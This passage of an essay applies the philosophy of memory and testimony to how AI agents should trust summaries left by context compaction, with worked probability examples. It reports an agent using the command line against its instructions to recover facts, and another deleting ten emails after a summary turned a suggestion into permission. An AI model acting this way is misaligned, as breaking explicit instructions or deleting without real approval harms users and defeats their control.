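Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, also found that agents may not check their stored notes. Claude Sonnet 5 had instructions for using a memory store that held four useful notes about its coding task, but it never consulted the store in 114 turns. In a longer test, Saha showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten facts once and then compacted its history 108 times. The facts were missing from 106 of the summaries. When the final task asked for them, the agent searched its old session files and found all ten, despite instructions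 not to use the command line.

The agent had a reason to search because it knew something was missing, but a plausible false detail gives an agent no such reason. In one of Saha's pilot runs, a summary included the claim that the agent had kept all ten facts, but the summary contained none of them.

Searching can also fail when the agent does suspect a problem. In another of Saha's runs, the agent had to audit 64 files in 16 phases. After many compactions, it came to believe in a "Phase 52" that covered files 203 to 206. It searched the transcript 37 times for the phase's instructions, which had never existed, and later summaries still repeated the false plan. Saha ran each version of the long test only once. The model was small, so these failures may be less common in stronger agents.

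Even a sensible search can return the gist and miss the detail. *Recall What Is Missing* (2026) gives the example of a question about which ailment a man named Sam had because of his weight. A standard search ranked a general warning about his health fourth and the record with his diagnosis, gastritis, 41st. The agent saw only the top ten results, so it would have missed the answer.

Searching also takes time and money, especially if another model has to reread long stretches of the history. Sometimes there is nothing left to search. Anthropic's compaction prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, tells the summarizing model that the original history "may not be accessible" later. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which compares several memory systems, lists Mastra as overwriting its log of observations and keeping no link to their sources. An agent that relies on such a log is in much the same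 position as the warned person.

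## How much trust an inherited memory deserves

An agent that continues from a summary is much like a person who remembers a fact but has forgotten how they learned it. Both rely on an *inherited memory*, a record that they can no longer compare with the original experience from memory alone. The agent can't tell from its context window whether the summary matches the stored transcript, though it may be able to open the transcript and check.

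Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder. The agent offers to review the old files and list the ones nobody needs, and the user replies, "Yes, review them." When the conversation history later fills the context window, the model writes in its summary, "The user approved deleting the old files." Deletion is a normal next step, so the error fits the gist, and the rest of the summary gives no reason to question it. In one of Wang and colleagues' inbox sessions, a similar change from suggesting to deleting led an agent to delete ten emails.

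Philosophers disagree about when a person is *justified* in believing what they remember, meaning roughly that they have good enough reason to believe it. They developed their theories for people, but whether or not a language model has beliefs, an agent relies on claims when it decides what to do, and the theories can be applied to that reliance.

### Carrying justification forward

In *Content Preservation*, Burge (1993) starts from Descartes's remark that someone who reaches the end of a long deduction can't hold all the earlier steps in mind and only remembers having gone through them. Burge argues that memory preserves each step together with its justification, so the person can build on it without proving it again. He also argues that they don't need a separate argument that their memory is reliable. All reasoning takes time, so if relying on memory always required a premise about memory,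 all reasoning would need one.

Burge also defends the *Acceptance Principle*, the view that people are entitled to accept an intelligible claim that another person or their own memory presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to.

Philosophers call views like this *preservationism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* separates two claims that go by that name. The first is that a justified belief stays justified as long as it stays in memory, which would explain how people can know things after forgetting the evidence. Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, gives the example of his belief that Lincoln was killed in Ford's Theater, which he must have picked up from some teacher or history book. The second, which the philosopher Alexander Jackson describes as "garbage in, garbage out", is that memory can't add justification that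 was never there.

Two agents may inherit identical summaries saying that the user approved deleting the files, when one user did and the other approved only a review. On the preservative view, the first agent inherits a justified belief and the second an unjustified one, because the model that wrote the second summary had the user's message in its context window and got it wrong. Some philosophers hold instead that only a person's present situation matters, so they would treat the two agents alike. The preservative view seems right about the two records, but neither agent can tell which one it is, so the view doesn't help either of them decide whether to delete the files.

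Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, object to the view of human memory as a "Hall of Records" that keeps files unchanged, because what people already believe affects what they store and can retrieve. In their example, Sophie and Sam both learned for good reasons that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus, and both have forgotten those reasons. Sophie still remembers the fact only because it fits with other things she learned in an excellent course. Sam remembers it only because it fits with a crackpot's book, which credits the Vikings with inventing the light bulb but takes no position on Columbus. Christensen and Kornblith think Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not.

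Something similar could happen in a summary. If the model is already treating the task as freeing up disk space, approval to delete fits that task better than approval to review, so the wrong version may last through several rewrites. Each rewrite could also introduce a new error. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that justification weakens over time because memory has had more opportunities to go wrong. For a summary, the number of compactions probably matters more than the time elapsed. If each compaction had an independent 2% chance of altering a claim, the claim would have about an 82% chance of remaining unaltered after ten.

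Default trust in memory might still be justified even if these objections refute preservationism. Matthen (2010), in *Is Memory Preservation?*, agrees with Burge that people may use what they remember without first arguing that their memory is reliable, but denies that memory simply preserves content.

### Forgetting a reason to doubt

In *Memory as a generative epistemic source*, Lackey (2005) argues that memory can add justification. Senor describes her two main cases in detail.

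Nora's friends have convinced her that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, who is very reliable but whom she knows to be an atheist, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. He catches her off guard, and she believes him. Years later she has forgotten her view of atheists but still believes what Calvin told her. Lackey thinks Nora didn't know it at first, because she had a *defeater*, a reason to doubt it, but that she knows it now that the defeater is gone.

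Senor replies that a forgotten defeater still counts against a belief, just as forgotten evidence still supports one. He also argues that even if Lackey is right about Nora, her memory created no new support. The support came from Calvin, and forgetting only removed what had been blocking it.

A small change to the deletion example gives it the same structure. The user writes, "Delete the old files," then a minute later, "Actually, just review them for now," and the summary keeps only the first message. The agent has lost its reason to doubt that it may delete the files. Some philosophers would say that it should now believe it has permission, because all its remaining evidence supports that belief. That is hard to accept, since it means an agent can become more justified in deleting files by losing the instruction not to.

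Lackey's case doesn't commit her to this. What Calvin told Nora was true, and the defeater she forgot was a prejudice she should never have had, whereas the user's second message was excellent evidence.

In Lackey's other case, Arthur hears from his aunt that the mayor takes bribes, which is true. The news media all falsely deny it, but Arthur doesn't follow the news. Lackey thinks he doesn't know about the bribes, because he ought to have seen the reports, and they would have given him reason to doubt. She thinks he does know once the cover-up becomes public, although he has learned nothing new. Senor disagrees, and compares Arthur to a man who buys a car without paying the sales tax. Repealing the tax two months later doesn't make his purchase legitimate.

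By Lackey's reasoning, a belief could also lose its justification because of evidence that the believer should have looked at but didn't. An agent with access to its stored transcript is in this position, unlike a person who has only their own memory. If a careful agent would look up the user's message before deleting anything, that message counts against the belief even if the agent never opens the file.

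Lackey also discusses people who perceive something while their attention is elsewhere and form a belief about it only later, from memory. The Brains Blog's *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (2019) accepts the generative view but finds this defense of it unconvincing. Senor accepts that memory produces a new belief in such cases. These cases suggest a reason to quote in summaries. If the summarizing model copies "Yes, review them" word for word, a later reader can notice the word *review* even if the model overlooked its importance, which the reader couldn't do from a paraphrase.

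Wang and Michaelian, in *The Generationist Turn in the Epistemology of Memory*, report that the generative side has gradually come to dominate the debate. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, set demanding conditions for memory to generate justification in a substantive sense, and producing something new isn't enough to meet them. They think some cases do meet them, and draw on research on event completion, in which people remember parts of an event they never saw.

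### Reconstruction and reliability

Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, defends a more radical view, the simulation theory. On this theory, to remember is to imagine the past "in a reliable manner", using the same general ability that people use to imagine the future. A memory can be genuine even if it contains no information that the person kept from the event, as long as the process that produced it tends to give mostly accurate results under normal conditions.

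On this view, a person who recognizes *doctor* from a list that didn't include it is misremembering, because a reliable process has gone wrong on this occasion. Michaelian reserves the word *confabulation* for the output of an unreliable process, which may be true by luck. His example is a patient with a severe head injury who said that he had won a running race the day before and that someone had put his prize, a piece of meat, on his right knee. The man had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race.

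Michaelian's third category, *relearning*, fits agents better. Someone who reads an old diary and believes they remember what it describes may only be relearning it, since all the content comes from the page. If the diary is wrong, they relearn something false. An agent does the same when it reads a false summary line such as "The user approved deleting the old files." The agent reads the line accurately, and the error comes from the process that wrote it.

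So the agent should ask how reliable that process is, but the answer depends on how broadly one describes the process. Min and Chen traced almost all the exact identifiers in summaries to a source, yet altered constraints were the most common pattern in failed runs. The same model may be reliable about file names and unreliable about permissions, and a single error rate for the whole summary would hide the difference. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects any theory that ties justification to reliability. The practical answer here is to use the error rate for the narrowest kind of claim anyone has measured.

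In *Generative memory* (2011), an earlier version of his theory, Michaelian held that a person remembers something only if it is true and doesn't go too far beyond what they originally took in. He considers this limit unavoidably vague. That vagueness is awkward for permissions, because replacing *reviewing* with *deleting* changes only one word but could cause the user to lose all their old files.

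### A summary as testimony

The agent reads the summary rather than writing it from memory, so the summary may be closer to testimony. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, introduces the dispute over testimony with the example of a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane. You have no particular reason to trust or distrust her. Followers of Thomas Reid think you may believe her anyway, and Burge's Acceptance Principle supports the same view. Followers of David Hume, known as reductionists, think you first need independent reason to consider her sincere and competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, one of their main motives is the worry that trusting people by default is gullible.

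On an anti-reductionist view like Reid's, the agent could be entitled to believe that the user approved the deletion, even though the user didn't. As Graham explains Burge's theory, a source has to be reliable in normal conditions, but a listener can still be entitled to believe it when it lies or makes a mistake. The listener can even keep this entitlement when conditions stop being normal, as long as they have no reason to suspect the change. A reductionist would ask for evidence that the summarizing model reports permissions correctly, such as measured error rates or a record of earlier checks.

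The dispute matters less than it seems to for an agent that knows how summaries go wrong. Reid's followers also withdraw their trust when there are stronger reasons for doubt, and studies of constraints altered in summaries provide such reasons. The two sides still disagree about claims that nobody has evidence for or against.

A summary is arguably not testimony, because a language model doesn't assert anything, but Christensen and Kornblith's discussion suggests that this matters little. They compare Ben learning the time from Mary with Ben learning it from a clock, and find no relevant difference in how perception supports his belief. If Ben discovered that he had hallucinated Mary's remark, he would lose his justification for believing it. A summary's reader depends on what produced it, whether the summary is more like Mary or the clock.

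Some philosophers treat a person's own memory as testimony from their past self, like a diary. One objection is that this view makes every remembered belief equally justified, even if the person originally had much better evidence for some than for others. This may be a serious flaw in an account of human memory, but the view fits many AI context summaries quite well, because they present observations and guesses in the same plain sentences. A handoff prompt that attributes the summary to another model doesn't distinguish between the two.

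Some philosophers count a notebook as part of its owner's memory. Michaelian objects that biological memory, unlike a notebook, doesn't simply preserve what goes in. A model-written summary resembles both, because its text stays fixed between compactions but the model reconstructed the events when writing it.

### What a known bias does to the rest of the record

Every source contains errors, but if 95% of a summary's claims are correct, each one is likely to be true in the absence of other evidence. An agent can therefore still be entitled to rely on the summary when it knows that false claims tend to fit the gist and that any plausible sentence might be one of them.

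The bias makes plausibility a poor test of whether a claim is true. People often check a claim by asking whether it fits with everything else they know. The value of this test depends on how much more often true claims fit than false ones. Suppose that 90% of the claims in a summary are true, and that 95% of the true claims fit the context.

- If errors are arbitrary and only 10% of them fit, a claim that fits has a 98.8% chance of being true.
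- If errors lean towards the gist and 90% of them fit, the chance is only 90.5%.

In the second case, the agent has learned almost nothing from the fit. It has as much reason to trust the claim as it had before the test, so the bias doesn't discredit the whole record. But the agent shouldn't be more confident just because the summary is coherent, since Sam's beliefs about the Vikings are coherent too.

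Some claims in a summary deserve less trust than others. If the agent has evidence that summarizing models turn requests into broader permissions, it has a specific reason to doubt the sentence about deletion, but that evidence gives it no reason to doubt that the project has a folder of old files. The agent may be entitled to believe that the user discussed those files and agreed to something, but it would need to find the message before believing that the user agreed to deletion.

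### Trusting some claims more than others

This leads to graded trust, which means relying more on themes and goals and less on names, numbers, permissions and statements that something didn't happen. Part of the argument is that a vague claim is at least as likely to be true as a precise claim that implies it. "The user approved deleting the old files" can't be true unless "the user approved something about the old files" is also true. In the deletion example, the vague claim is true and the precise one is false. The philosophers Sven Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann use a similar idea to defend the generative view, arguing that memory can make up for a badly formed belief by simplifying it into something more likely to be true.

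People's memory for exact details usually fades before their memory for the gist. The evidence on agents supports lower trust in inherited permissions and instructions, but is less clear about names and numbers. An agent can reasonably trust a file path that the summarizing model had room to copy, but should be more careful with a number that the model had to count or work out.

Statements that something didn't happen are weak for a different reason. A single message can support "the user approved X", but "the user set no restrictions" depends on the whole history. A summary's failure to mention a restriction is also weak evidence that there was none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user set a particular restriction, and that summaries keep 23% of such restrictions, which is the average for the model-written summaries in Wang and colleagues' main test. If the summary doesn't mention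 the restriction, the chance that it exists falls only to about 44%.

The table applies graded trust to four claims that might appear in the summary of the folder session.

| Claim | How it could go wrong | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "The user is tidying an old project" | The model misunderstood the task | Rely on it unless something conflicts with it |
| "There are 412 old files" | The model miscounted, or the number has changed | Count again if the number matters |
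| "The user approved deleting the old files" | The model turned a likely next step into a permission | Find the user's message before deleting anything |
| "The user set no restrictions" | The model left one out | Search the transcript before relying on it |

### Objections to graded trust

A reader can't always tell gist from detail. The model might have written "The user wants the old files gone," which sounds like a general goal but could still lead the agent to delete them. Sorting claims by what they would allow the agent to do is therefore safer than sorting them by how general they sound. This helps with deletions and payments, where the dangerous action is obvious, but less when a small misunderstanding affects many ordinary steps, none of which looks risky.

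The gist can also be wrong. If the model has mistaken the purpose of the whole session, trusting themes over details is a mistake, because the correct details would look out of place. Saha's agent kept returning to a "Phase 52" that had never existed, and a reader of its summaries would have taken the phase for part of the plan. A partial remedy is to keep the user's original request next to the summary, as in Min and Chen's setup, so that the agent can check the theme against it. But the user may have changed their mind since making that request.

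Then there is the cost. An agent that checked every sentence against the transcript would lose most of the benefit of having a summary. Complete checking isn't possible for a person either, because remembering the result of a check relies on memory again. Graded trust avoids this only if the agent checks selectively. A simple rule is to check a claim when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *L* is the loss from acting on it if it is false, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose *p* is 0.98 and searching the transcript takes two minutes. If a wrongful deletion would take 500 minutes to repair, the expected loss is ten minutes, so the search is worthwhile. If a mistaken theme would waste 20 minutes, the expected loss is 24 seconds, and it isn't. The rule assumes that a search would reveal the error, which it doesn't always do, and that the agent has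 a decent estimate of *p*. At present it would have to borrow one from studies of other models and other tasks.

The summarizing model could save some of this work by leaving a permission blank when it isn't sure what the user agreed to. But if it has misread approval for a review as approval for a deletion, it may be sure of its reading and record the wrong permission.

Defenders of reconstructive memory also argue, more generally, that these errors may be worth accepting. Michaelian argues in the 2011 article that reconstruction helps make memory reliable, because people usually infer correctly where a memory came from, using features such as vivid detail. The philosophers Katherine Puddifoot and Lisa Bortolotti similarly argue that the mechanisms behind some false memories improve people's chances of having true beliefs overall. Mak and colleagues' sleepers fit this pattern, since more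 of the words they recalled were right, but more of their errors were lures.

The reply may well be correct about accuracy, but a reader also needs to be able to notice the errors that remain. Suppose two summaries each make 100 claims. The first contains ten errors, but eight are so odd that the agent spots them. The second comes from a model that is better at reconstructing what probably happened. It contains only five errors, but they are all plausible and the agent spots just one. The agent will believe four false claims from the second summary and two from the first, even though the second is more accurate.
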